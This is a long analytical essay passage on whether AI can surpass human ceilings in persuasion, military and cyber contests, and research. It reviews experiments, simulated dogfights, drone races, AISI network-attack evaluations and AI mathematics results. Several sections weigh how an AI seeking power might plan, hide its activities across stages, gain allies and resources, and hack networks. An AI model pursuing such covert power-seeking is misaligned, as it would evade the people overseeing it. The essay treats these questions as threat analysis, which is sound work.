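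An AI would also find this kind of persuasion hard to practise. "AI as Normal Technology", an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, contrasts AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, with skills that are hard to simulate and where mistakes have serious consequences. Even when practice is easy to get, it has made AI models only a little more persuasive so far. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 real conversations to train a program that predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive. Choosing replies this way added 2.3 points to the effect of open-source models, but only about 0.6 points for the leading commercial ones.

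The 2026 results contradict the broader idea that trained people are already near the limit of persuasion, at least in text conversations between strangers. They barely test the narrower prediction. The donation experiment comes closest, because giving to charity costs the giver money, but the most anyone could lose was a pound that the researchers had just given them, and many donors were presumably glad to help.

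Narayanan and Kapoor could also object that the humans lacked simple tools. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, and persuaders could not start typing until their partner had replied. They acknowledge that this may have slowed people who would normally paste in prepared answers. Since speed seems to explain most of the AI's lead, a canvasser with a good file of prepared facts might close much of the gap.

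### Reaching people outside an experiment

The preprint's claims have narrowed since it first appeared in June 2026. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes the original conclusion that AI was more persuasive than the "most prepared, incentivized, and expert humans we could recruit". The November version limits this conclusion to text conversations and the experts tested. It adds that experienced negotiators, politicians, or people we already trust, such as friends and doctors, might do better.

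Distrust of AI seems to be a weaker barrier to persuasion than one might expect. Participants in the election experiments knew they were talking to a chatbot, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated does not make them less persuasive. People also did not notice falsehoods, as the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of just 0.05 with listeners' sense that their partner had made things up.

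Getting people to listen is harder. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that AI systems are persuasive but argues that turning this into real influence may be more difficult. A firm quoted in CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* sent more than 3 million texts before the 2026 American midterm elections and got about 35,000 conversations, or one for every 86 texts. If one person in 25 changed their vote, as in the American experiment, and a third of those changes lasted, the texts would gain about 470 votes. A more persuasive model would raise that number, and so would getting more people to reply.

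Tadepalli goes further than Simon, arguing that there is no evidence of AI persuasion working in the real world even though every campaign and intelligence agency has access to it. This lack of evidence is a good reason to doubt that current systems can swing elections at will. It is weaker evidence against a modest effect, because nobody could detect an effect of 470 votes in an election result, and anyone running a covert campaign would try to hide it.

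In each conversation in the experiments, also, only one side tried to persuade, so nobody has measured what happens when a rival replies the next day with its own AI. If two equally good systems cancelled each other out, neither side would gain, however persuasive each would have been alone. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the advantage might then go to the companies that supply the systems, since they could decide which positions their models will argue for.

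## Military and cyber conflict

Opposing armies can cancel out each other's efforts, as rival persuaders can, and so can hackers and the people who defend networks. Who wins a war is a zero-sum question, although war as a whole is not strictly zero-sum, since both sides usually lose lives and wealth. A small advantage can therefore matter a great deal even near a performance ceiling. A pilot who can turn slightly more tightly than the enemy may win most of their fights, whereas a transcriber who already gets 99 per cent of the words right has little left to gain.

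### Small leads in zero-sum contests

Economists often model contests with a simple formula. If the two sides have strengths A and B, the first side wins with probability

A^r / (A^r + B^r)

The exponent r measures how much the result depends on strength rather than luck. When r is 1, the contest is like a lottery in which each side's strength is its number of tickets. As r rises, the stronger side wins more often. The table shows the stronger side's chance of winning.

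| r | 5% stronger | 20% stronger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 55% |
| 5 | 56% | 71% |
| 20 | 73% | 97% |
| 50 | 92% | Over 99.9% |

If no agent could be more than 5 per cent stronger than the best humans, those humans would be close to the ceiling by most standards. But where r is 50, an agent at the ceiling would still beat them 92 per cent of the time.

If both sides double their strength, the formula gives the same odds as before. Each may still have to improve, because a side that didn't would fall behind. Equal improvement can also do harm without changing the odds. If both sides get better at striking first, for example, neither is more likely to win, but each has more reason to attack early.

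### Barak and Edelman on long-range strategy

The formula doesn't specify where a far more intelligent side would get its extra strength. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over by playing “3-dimensional chess”* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued that an AI would gain least from seeing further ahead than its enemies, a commonly suggested source of that strength.

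They classify goals by how soon anyone can judge the result. Engineers can test a bridge design or a piece of software as soon as it is finished, so these are short-term goals, and so is winning a game of chess. A ten-year strategy for a company or a country is a long-term goal, because nobody can assess it with confidence until the company or country has tried it. The argument then runs as follows:

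1. The further ahead people predict, the larger their errors, until even the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. Weather forecasts have a limit of this kind.
2. Politics and business involve many people who are hard to predict and who react to each other, so extra analytical skill stops helping at long range.
3. An AI would therefore have its largest advantage in shorter tasks, such as engineering and hacking, where Barak and Edelman expect it to surpass people.
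4. People can use AI for those tasks too. The contest that matters is between an AI that plans for itself and people who have AI engineers and advisers, and in that contest neither side has a large advantage.

Barak and Edelman also expect people to keep control of strategy because checking a plan is easier than finding it. An AI adviser can explain that selling a product at a loss will increase market share, and a manager can judge the explanation. A strategy justified only by an enormous tree of moves and countermoves would require blind trust, but they see little evidence that such strategies work outside games.

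Barak and Edelman draw their evidence about people from the Swedish army's entrance tests. Doctors scored 1.2 standard deviations above the average, chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees 0.85, and members of parliament 0.7. The chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors. If quick information processing were the key to leadership, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above the average.

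The Swedish scores are weaker evidence than they look, because firms choose leaders for many qualities. Suppose firms pick the most suitable person in every thousand, and intelligence correlates with suitability at only 0.25. The people they pick would then average 0.84 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, almost exactly the figure for large firms. So the data are compatible with intelligence helping at every level, as long as other qualities matter more. The data also cover only humans, so they cannot show what an intelligence far outside the human range would achieve.

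Step 4 depends on people continuing to add something to their tools. Barak and Edelman mention a case where they apparently stopped. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and a chess engine consistently beat engines playing alone. There seem to have been no major tournaments for such teams since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human no longer added anything. If the same happened in strategy, people would only be approving their tools' decisions.

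### Replanning instead of predicting

Critics of the essay object that a good strategist doesn't need elaborate long-range plans. An AI could make short-range plans, where its advantage is largest, and revise them whenever the situation changes.

Suppose that an enemy unit moves at random, so the best guess of its location is always its last known position. After one hour it is typically 1 kilometre from there, and the distance grows with the square root of the time. A commander whose orders take 16 hours to reach the troops will typically send them to a place 4 kilometres from the enemy, while one whose orders take an hour will typically be wrong by 1 kilometre. The faster commander is four times as accurate, even though neither could predict the enemy's location any better.

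Barak and Edelman could answer that quick reactions are a short-term skill that people can get from their own AI tools. They count systems that drive cars or carry out trades as short-term AI. But people get the full benefit only if they let the tools act without approval. If an officer takes half an hour to review each recommendation, that side acts on information at least half an hour old, however fast its software is. The dispute is partly about how much control people would give up to avoid losing.

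Critics also point out that not everything in the long run is chaotic. Money, factories and better technology are useful in almost any future, so a planner can accumulate them for decades without knowing exactly what it will need them for. This is a good reason to doubt that chaos makes long-term planning useless, although human governments and companies already follow the same strategy. Critics also object that people would have to tell their short-term AI exactly what they want, which can be hard in a fast conflict, while an AI pursuing its own aims would not have to explain them to anyone.

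### Negotiation in *Diplomacy*

The board game *Diplomacy* tests planning and negotiation together. Seven players each control a European power before the First World War. Each turn they negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and their promises are not binding. There are no dice, so a player who cannot find allies rarely does well.

In 2022 Meta reported that its program Cicero had played 40 games of Diplomacy in an online league without the other players knowing it was a program. Each game has seven players, so equally skilled players would average 14.3 per cent of the points. Cicero averaged 25.8 per cent and its opponents 12.4 per cent. Cicero ranked in the top tenth of participants who had played more than one game.

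Cicero planned afresh each turn instead of working out a campaign in advance. It used the board and the conversations so far to predict what everyone would do next, chose moves that suited those predictions, and wrote messages to match. The result supports the critics' claim that frequent replanning can replace long foresight, even when success depends on allies.

Cicero's league results do not show that it was better than the best humans, since a tenth of the regular participants did about as well or better. The league also allowed only a few minutes for each round of talks, which favours fast typists. Winning a board game is also a short-term goal by Barak and Edelman's definition. A real war has no agreed list of legal moves, and it can last for years while the participants hide how strong they are.

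### Dogfights in a simulator

Close combat between two aircraft is a much shorter task. The AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended on 20 August 2020 with five simulated dogfights between an F-16 pilot and a program built by the small contractor Heron Systems. The program won all five, according to Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that hosted the event. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the pilot, known only by the call sign Banger, had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently graduated from the Air Force's course for weapons instructors.

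The score alone is weak evidence, because a pilot with a 45 per cent chance of winning each fight would lose five in a row about one time in twenty. Banger also never fired a shot, according to the Center for Public Integrity, which is better evidence. Both sides flew the same simulated aircraft, and the program had to stay within the F-16's physical limits, so its advantage came from manoeuvring and aiming. In that narrow task, a highly trained human was well below the ceiling.

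But the simulation left out much of what makes air combat difficult:

- The program had perfect information, as C4ISRNET notes, whereas a real pilot has to find the enemy and may lose sight of it.
- Both sides had only guns. Missiles would have let them attack from much further away, where radar and stealth matter more than tight turns.
- Banger flew with a joystick and a virtual-reality headset, without the physical sensations of flight.
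- Neither side could die in a collision. The program took head-on shots that safety rules discourage pilots from practising, and Banger said that it exploited their reluctance to take such risks.

The last point may matter less in a real war. Aviation Week's *DARPA* reports that those rules apply only in training, although they build habits that pilots take into combat. An aircraft without a pilot can also accept a risk of collision that would be reckless for a person, so some of the program's advantage came from taking more risk.

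Banger had the advantage of being able to learn between fights, which the rules prevented the program from doing. In the last fight, Banger descended towards the minimum permitted altitude. Earlier versions of Heron's program had flown too low in almost half of their defensive fights, but the developers had since worked on that fault, and the tactic failed. A pilot with weeks to study the program might have found another weakness, as the researchers who beat KataGo did in Go.

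Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who ran the DARPA programme, told Fortune (2020) that the result came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers". The result still shows that an AI can react and aim better than an expert when it has data on where everything is.

### Drone races against champions

Drone racing removes some of these doubts because the aircraft are real. Human racers steer a drone through a series of gates, wearing goggles that show the view from its camera. In 2023 a University of Zurich team built the first autonomous drone to beat human champions, which won 15 of 25 races against three of them. But the races took place in the team's own laboratory. TU Delft, whose team later competed for the same distinction, points out that the Zurich researchers controlled the track and the hardware.

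In April 2025 the Delft team won a competition in Abu Dhabi, where the organisers had designed the drone hardware and the course. Its drone beat 13 other autonomous drones and then three former world champions in a knockout tournament. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which used one camera and a motion sensor and did all its computing on board. The drone reached about 100 kilometres an hour. According to Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*, it completed two laps of the 11-gate course in 16.56 seconds and sent commands to its motors 500 times a second.

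The drone learned to fly in a fast simulator by trying the course millions of times. Barak and Edelman's essay helps explain why this worked. If each step of a task might end in failure, a learner reaches the goal less often on longer tasks, and so gets less information from each attempt. A race lasts only seconds and the simulator can restart it at once, whereas a general may take part in only one or two wars and can't replay them.

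A human pilot, MinChan Kim of Korea, won the next contest in January 2026 against a drone from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi. ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026) reports that the TII drone had flown the fastest autonomous lap of the event, in 12.03 seconds, while the Delft drone's best was 12.83. No drone with the same motors could fly that lap in half the time, so these drones are not far from a ceiling. But a lead of 6 per cent is enough to win almost every race that both drones finish.

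The autonomous drones did not always finish their races. Khaleej Times' *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره.. "مينتشان كيم" يهزم الطائرات ذاتية القيادة في أبوظبي* describes how Kim often let the AI lead at first, flew cleanly and waited for it to make a mistake. Kim and the AI had won four races each when the AI drone hit a gate in the ninth and could not recover. A TII researcher said that unfamiliar lighting could confuse the drone's camera and that turbulence from another drone could disturb its sensors. In an earlier race between four autonomous drones, only one finished.

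A score of 5–4 is too close to show who was better, and engineers will probably fix some of these faults. But the AI's problems began when another aircraft disturbed the air around it, even though Kim was not trying to blind, jam or shoot it down.

### A simulated network attack

Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at hacking, among other tasks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested AI models' hacking ability in simulations. One simulation, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 computers. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Each model gets up to 100 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt.

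In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The table combines their first results with those AISI published in May.

| Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 |
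| GPT-5.5, later report | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |

The newer version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to rank these models. A model that succeeds six times in ten could have a true success rate from about 26 to 88 per cent, and one that succeeds three times, from about 7 to 65 per cent. The change from no complete attacks to several is much firmer evidence than the order of the models.

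A small improvement on each step could explain the rise from three successes to six. If the steps are equally hard and independent, finishing all 32 steps 30 per cent of the time requires a success rate of 96.3 per cent per step, and finishing them 60 per cent of the time requires 98.4 per cent.

None of this shows that the models are better hackers than the best humans. A human expert can finish the same attack in an estimated 20 hours, so a model that finishes it has at most shown greater speed and availability. Those advantages can still be very valuable, because few organisations can hire the necessary experts, and an expert can work on only one attack at a time, while a model's owner can run many copies at once. To show performance beyond the best humans, a model would have to complete attacks that they cannot, even with plenty of time.

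The simulated networks are also small and undefended, and AISI gives the model access to them at the start. A real defender might notice the attack halfway through and shut the model out. The completion rates therefore measure how well a model carries out a long task, not whether it would beat a competent defender using a similar model.

### Forces and industry

A more skilful side may still lose to a larger one. During the First World War the engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out a simple model of battles in which everyone can fire at everyone else. Each side loses troops at a rate that depends on the number of enemies and how effective each of them is. A side's fighting strength is then

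strength = effectiveness × number²

A larger army fires more shots and spreads the enemy's shots over more targets, so its advantage grows with the square of its size. An army outnumbered two to one needs troops who are four times as effective to have an equal chance, and one outnumbered ten to one needs troops who are a hundred times as effective.

A ceiling on individual performance therefore limits how far skill can make up for numbers. If human gunners hit with 40 per cent of their shots, a perfect gunner with the same weapon is only 2.5 times as effective, which makes up for being outnumbered by about 1.6 to one (√2.5). If the better side can also dodge half of the enemy's shots, it is five times as effective, which makes up for being outnumbered by about 2.2 to one (√5). Real battles fit the model only loosely, since armies can hide, retreat or attack one part of the enemy at a time,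 and a clever commander would try to avoid the kind of battle it describes. The figures also assume existing weapons, and an AI might gain far more by inventing new ones.

In a long war, the supply of weapons matters as well as how well each side uses them. A country that starts with 10,000 drones, builds 100 a day and loses 200 a day would run out after 100 days. Better tactics that cut its losses to 150 a day would double that time, and if it lost only 100 a day it could go on indefinitely. Planning can therefore save a great deal of material, but only for a country that has drones or can build them.

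An AI that began without an army would have to get one. Titotal's games against Stockfish illustrated that skill cannot overcome every material disadvantage, but the later handicap matches showed that it is easy to underestimate how large a disadvantage skill can overcome.

### Secrecy, allies and defenders with AI

Barak and Edelman suggest that an AI trying to take power might have to set up companies, win political campaigns in several countries and build laboratories without anyone noticing. If such a plan had 20 stages and a 95 per cent chance of staying secret at each, it would have a 36 per cent chance of staying secret throughout. At 99 per cent per stage, the chance would be 82 per cent. More intelligence could raise these odds, but some activities are hard to hide however carefully an agent plans them. A large factory uses electricity, buys materials and employs people, and investigators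 would also have AI to search the records.

Allies can matter more than skill. In the contest formula with r at 20, two equal sides have even odds, and an ally who adds 20 per cent to one side's strength raises its chance of winning to 97 per cent. People with AI advisers may find allies more easily than an AI acting for itself, because others would fear the AI more. They would lose this advantage if the AI hid its role behind a human leader, or if governments expected the AI to win and wanted to join it.

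In cyber conflict, the most important resource may be access to a model comparable to the opponent's. Attackers and defenders both look for flaws in software. An attacker needs only one usable flaw while a defender has to deal with all of them, but defenders can inspect their own systems first and repair what they find. Barak and Edelman also hope that AI will help people write much more software with mathematical proofs that it is secure, which would favour defenders. But a proof covers only the properties people thought to specify, and it may assume that the hardware works perfectly.

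AISI's results from July 2026 indicate roughly how long a lead lasts. In "The Last Ones", the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older. AISI also reports that the length of software task that AI can complete has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. If hacking has improved at the same rate, a model with a seven-month lead can complete tasks about three times as long. A defender with early access to the leading model could use those months to repair its systems before attackers could download anything as good, but organisations that take a year to install repairs would still be exposed.

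## Science, mathematics and engineering

The main reason to think that research has no ceiling near the human level is that inventions can remove existing limits on performance. A better weapon, for example, makes possible what even a perfect gunner could not do with the old one. Individual problems do have a ceiling, since nobody can improve on a complete proof of a theorem, but solutions tend to raise new questions. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the disproof soon led to further work in both fields.

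Research results also last, and people can copy them. Tinsley's judgement at checkers died with him, but anyone can use a published design without taking it away from others. Small gains also multiply, so seventy separate improvements of 1 per cent each make a machine twice as efficient.

Problems in a field can get harder even if they never run out. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated that each doubling of computer chip density now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. A field can therefore have much room for progress while each extra researcher, human or artificial, adds less than the one before.

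### Shannon's limit

In some branches of engineering, theory fixes the ceiling exactly and people have nearly reached it. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that every noisy communication channel has a maximum rate at which messages can get through almost free of errors. For a radio link with bandwidth B, signal power S and noise power N, the maximum in bits per second is

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

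A channel with a bandwidth of 1 megahertz and a signal 15 times as strong as the noise has a limit of 4 million bits per second. Engineers approach this limit with error-correcting codes, which add extra bits to a message so that the receiver can correct errors caused by noise. Shannon proved that codes close to the limit exist, but he gave no practical way to build one.

Engineers measure a code's gap from the Shannon limit in decibels, where a gap of d decibels means using 10^(d/10) times the minimum power. In 1993 French engineers presented "turbo codes", which came within about half a decibel of the limit, or 12 per cent more power than necessary. In 2001 Sae-Young Chung and colleagues designed a code with a theoretical gap of 0.0045 decibels. When they simulated it with blocks of 10 million bits, the gap was about 0.04 decibels, or less than 1 per cent extra power.

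A better code for that channel can save only this last 1 per cent, however intelligent its designer. Blocks of 10 million bits cause long delays, so codes for everyday use leave somewhat more room for improvement. The formula gives the limit for a given channel, but engineers can change the channel. Doubling the bandwidth in the example raises the limit from 4 to about 6.2 million bits per second, even though it also doubles the noise. Mobile networks became much faster through wider bands, more antennas and closer transmitters, as well as better codes.

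### Amodei's list of limits

Most research has no equivalent of Shannon's formula. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggests another way to think about its limits. An air force that is short of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. In the same way, Amodei argues, extra intelligence helps only until something else runs short, so people should ask what the "marginal returns to intelligence" are on each task. He lists five things that can hold them down:

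- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and experiments often have to follow one another because each builds on the last.
- Scarce data. Particle physicists have many theories but too few results from accelerators to choose between them.
- Complexity. Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can today.
- People. Laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials slow down the use of discoveries that already work.
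- Physical laws. A chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre, for example, and erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy.

Computing shows how severe the third limit can be. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Naam, who points out that a dollar now buys trillions of times as much computing power as in the 1950s, yet simulating chemistry is still hard. A trillion times the computing power is enough for a molecule with a million times as many atoms if the work grows with the square of the number of atoms, but for only 40 more particles if the work doubles with each one added.

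Amodei thinks most of these limits loosen over time. A better scientist may find a way to learn from cells in a dish what once required live animals, or may speed up the construction of a bigger particle accelerator. He therefore rejects both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little.

Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a tool such as gene editing or a new kind of microscope, and that these discoveries may account for more than half of the field's progress. He thinks AI could make them at least ten times as frequent. He argues that the same few researchers tend to make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck, and that many could have come sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, for example, but took another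 25 years to realise that it could edit genes.

This evidence relies on hindsight. In the 1980s CRISPR was one of many unexplained facts about bacteria, and the delay reflects a shortage of intelligence only if a cleverer biologist could have recognized at the time that it mattered. Researchers who make several discoveries may also have better laboratories and students. Amodei describes his predictions as guesses.

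### How one slow step limits the pace

Suppose that thinking takes half the time of a research project, and waiting for experiments takes the other half. Even infinitely fast thought would then only double the pace. In general, if thinking takes a fraction f of the time and becomes s times as fast,

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
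|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Google's AlphaEvolve system uses language models to rewrite programs, tests each version automatically and keeps the ones that score best. In 2025 Google reported that AlphaEvolve had made one operation in the training of its Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which shortened the training by 1 per cent. These figures imply that the operation took only about 5 per cent of the training time, so making it instantaneous would have saved no more than that.

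The formula assumes a fixed project plan, but better thinking can change the plan. A project might consist of ten experiments, each lasting a month and followed by a month of analysis. Instant analysis would cut the project from 20 months to 10. A researcher who also chose the experiments so well that five were enough would finish in five months, a quarter of the original time.

Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* describes how the gains from greater ability can multiply. If a weak programmer's plan has twice as many steps as necessary, and each step takes twice as long, the project takes four times as long. Large projects have many more layers of planning, so the losses can multiply further. The essay leaves open whether a superintelligent AI would be three times or a thousand times as productive as people in AI research. Three is plausible if each advance requires a lot of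 routine work first, and a thousand if people constantly overlook breakthroughs that their existing data would support.

### AI research by AI

An Anthropic test shows wide headroom in one engineering task, speeding up a program that trains an AI model. By Anthropic's account, a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. Anthropic's models made it about three times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026.

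The best result is therefore 13 times the person's, so a good engineer's first day of work leaves the program very far from the optimum. People might still get close to 52, because a team with a month would presumably do much better than one person in a day. There must also be a ceiling somewhere above 52, since the program cannot do more calculations per second than the chips allow.

Anthropic has nevertheless found no sustained doubling in the pace of its own development. The formula shows how both findings can be true. If tasks like this one made up 20 per cent of the work, doing them 52 times as fast would raise the overall pace by only 24 per cent. To double the pace, they would have to make up 51 per cent of the work. Training runs still occupy expensive computers for long periods, and somebody still has to decide what to try.

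Deciding what to try and judging whether it worked may be the harder part of research to automate. An agent that can build whatever its plan requires gains little from that ability if the plan is poor. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published by Kirgis and colleagues in July 2026, had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work on the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. This is evidence from only two cases, and stronger models have appeared since.

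### Mathematics

Mathematicians don't have to wait for cells to grow or accelerators to run. If thinking is most of their work, better thinking should help them more than biologists.

Google tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems in 2025. It matched the best known solution on about 75 per cent of them and improved on it in about 20 per cent. A match does not prove that the solution is the best possible. One improvement was on the problem of how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous best. Mathematicians had proved only that more than 868 is impossible, so the true maximum could have been anywhere from 593 to 868.

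OpenAI went much further on 6 October 2026, when it released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company had tried the model on about 4,000 problems. If each group counts as one success, the model succeeded on about 9 per cent of them. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) cites a ranking by which the release includes 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics.

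OpenAI said nearly every manuscript came from one prompt to one agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating this claim as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Those failures would be better evidence of the model's limits than its successes.

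The most celebrated manuscripts concerned the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture related to the distribution of prime numbers. It states that all nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function have a real part of exactly 1/2. Earlier mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a region that narrows higher up the complex plane. One manuscript claimed that no zero has a real part above 7/8, and another gave a weaker bound of 11/12. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) reports that Alexander Dunn, whose earlier techniques contributed to the work, believed the weaker result was correct.

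Six weeks later, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. It made both bounds obsolete. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof a day later. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

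A person may also have solved the problem. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes a 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who worked without AI and had shared it with colleagues months earlier. Mathematicians were still reading it in late November. If the proof is correct, the best human was close behind the model on this problem or even ahead of it, although hardly anyone could match the model's three hours per result on the other problems. Understanding AI also warns that the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming.

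### Checking the results

When a model produces a proof in hours, checking becomes the slow step. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, took 88 hours to find and 17 to formalise and verify, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Almost two months after its release, mathematicians were still trying to follow it. At a week per manuscript, an expert would need about 15 working years to read all of the 722 manuscripts.

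Lean removes most of this work, but it checks only that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean. A person still has to confirm that this statement matches the one in the paper. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's release in which the manuscript requires a two-dimensional object but the Lean version omits that condition, as its documentation notes. For Navier–Stokes, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code does not correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, but a different one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

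Comparing statements with their intended meaning is much quicker than reading proofs. In another project that *LeanReviewBench* describes, the main theorem depends on 227 definitions and results, and a program picked out 14 of them for people to check this way.

Only about 42 per cent of the main results in OpenAI's October release have a Lean version, and the others are less reliable. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026)). It also revised 14 others. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a checking program called OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. OpenAI's own review had missed these mistakes,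 but the main conclusions survived revision. Agreement among AI reviewers is also a poor substitute for a formal proof. In another case, leading AI models checked a draft proof twelve times and found nothing wrong before OSVerify found an error.

Even a valid proof can establish less than its announcement suggests. On 26 October OpenAI said it had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematician Peter Woit objects that the proof establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes.

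People can often use a result without doing the slow reading needed to understand it. A company could run a faster algorithm, relying on a formal proof that none of its staff has read.

### Proven and assumed ceilings

A mathematical result can have much less practical value than its importance to mathematicians suggests. One of OpenAI's manuscripts reduces, in theory, the number of steps needed to multiply two large tables of numbers, an operation that accounts for much of the world's computing. The number of steps now grows with the size of the table to the power of 2.25 instead of about 2.37. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, this would cut the steps to about a third if nothing else changed. But the theory ignores fixed overhead, and nobody has yet found a practical case in which the new method is faster.

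The release is more revealing about ceilings that experts had assumed. Since 1971 many computer scientists had believed that multiplying two n-digit numbers requires at least on the order of n log n steps, and in 2019 two mathematicians found a method that achieved this. People seemed to have reached the optimum. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow 2026) lists a method that needs fewer steps. Later in October OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely assumed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve certain hard problems.

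The same model may also have confirmed a performance ceiling. The problem is to divide the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. An efficient method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8 per cent of the best possible number. Researchers had shown that no efficient method can guarantee more if the Unique Games Conjecture is true and P ≠ NP, as nearly all of them believe the latter to be. One of OpenAI's manuscripts gives a proof of the conjecture. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) lists the manuscript's main result as formalised in Lean, although the study did not check every such label.

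If that proof is right, greater intelligence cannot improve the guarantee for dividing networks, just as it cannot beat Shannon's limit. No one had proved the supposed limit on multiplication. People believed in it because skilled people had failed for decades to do better, which is also the usual evidence that humans are close to the ceiling in other fields.
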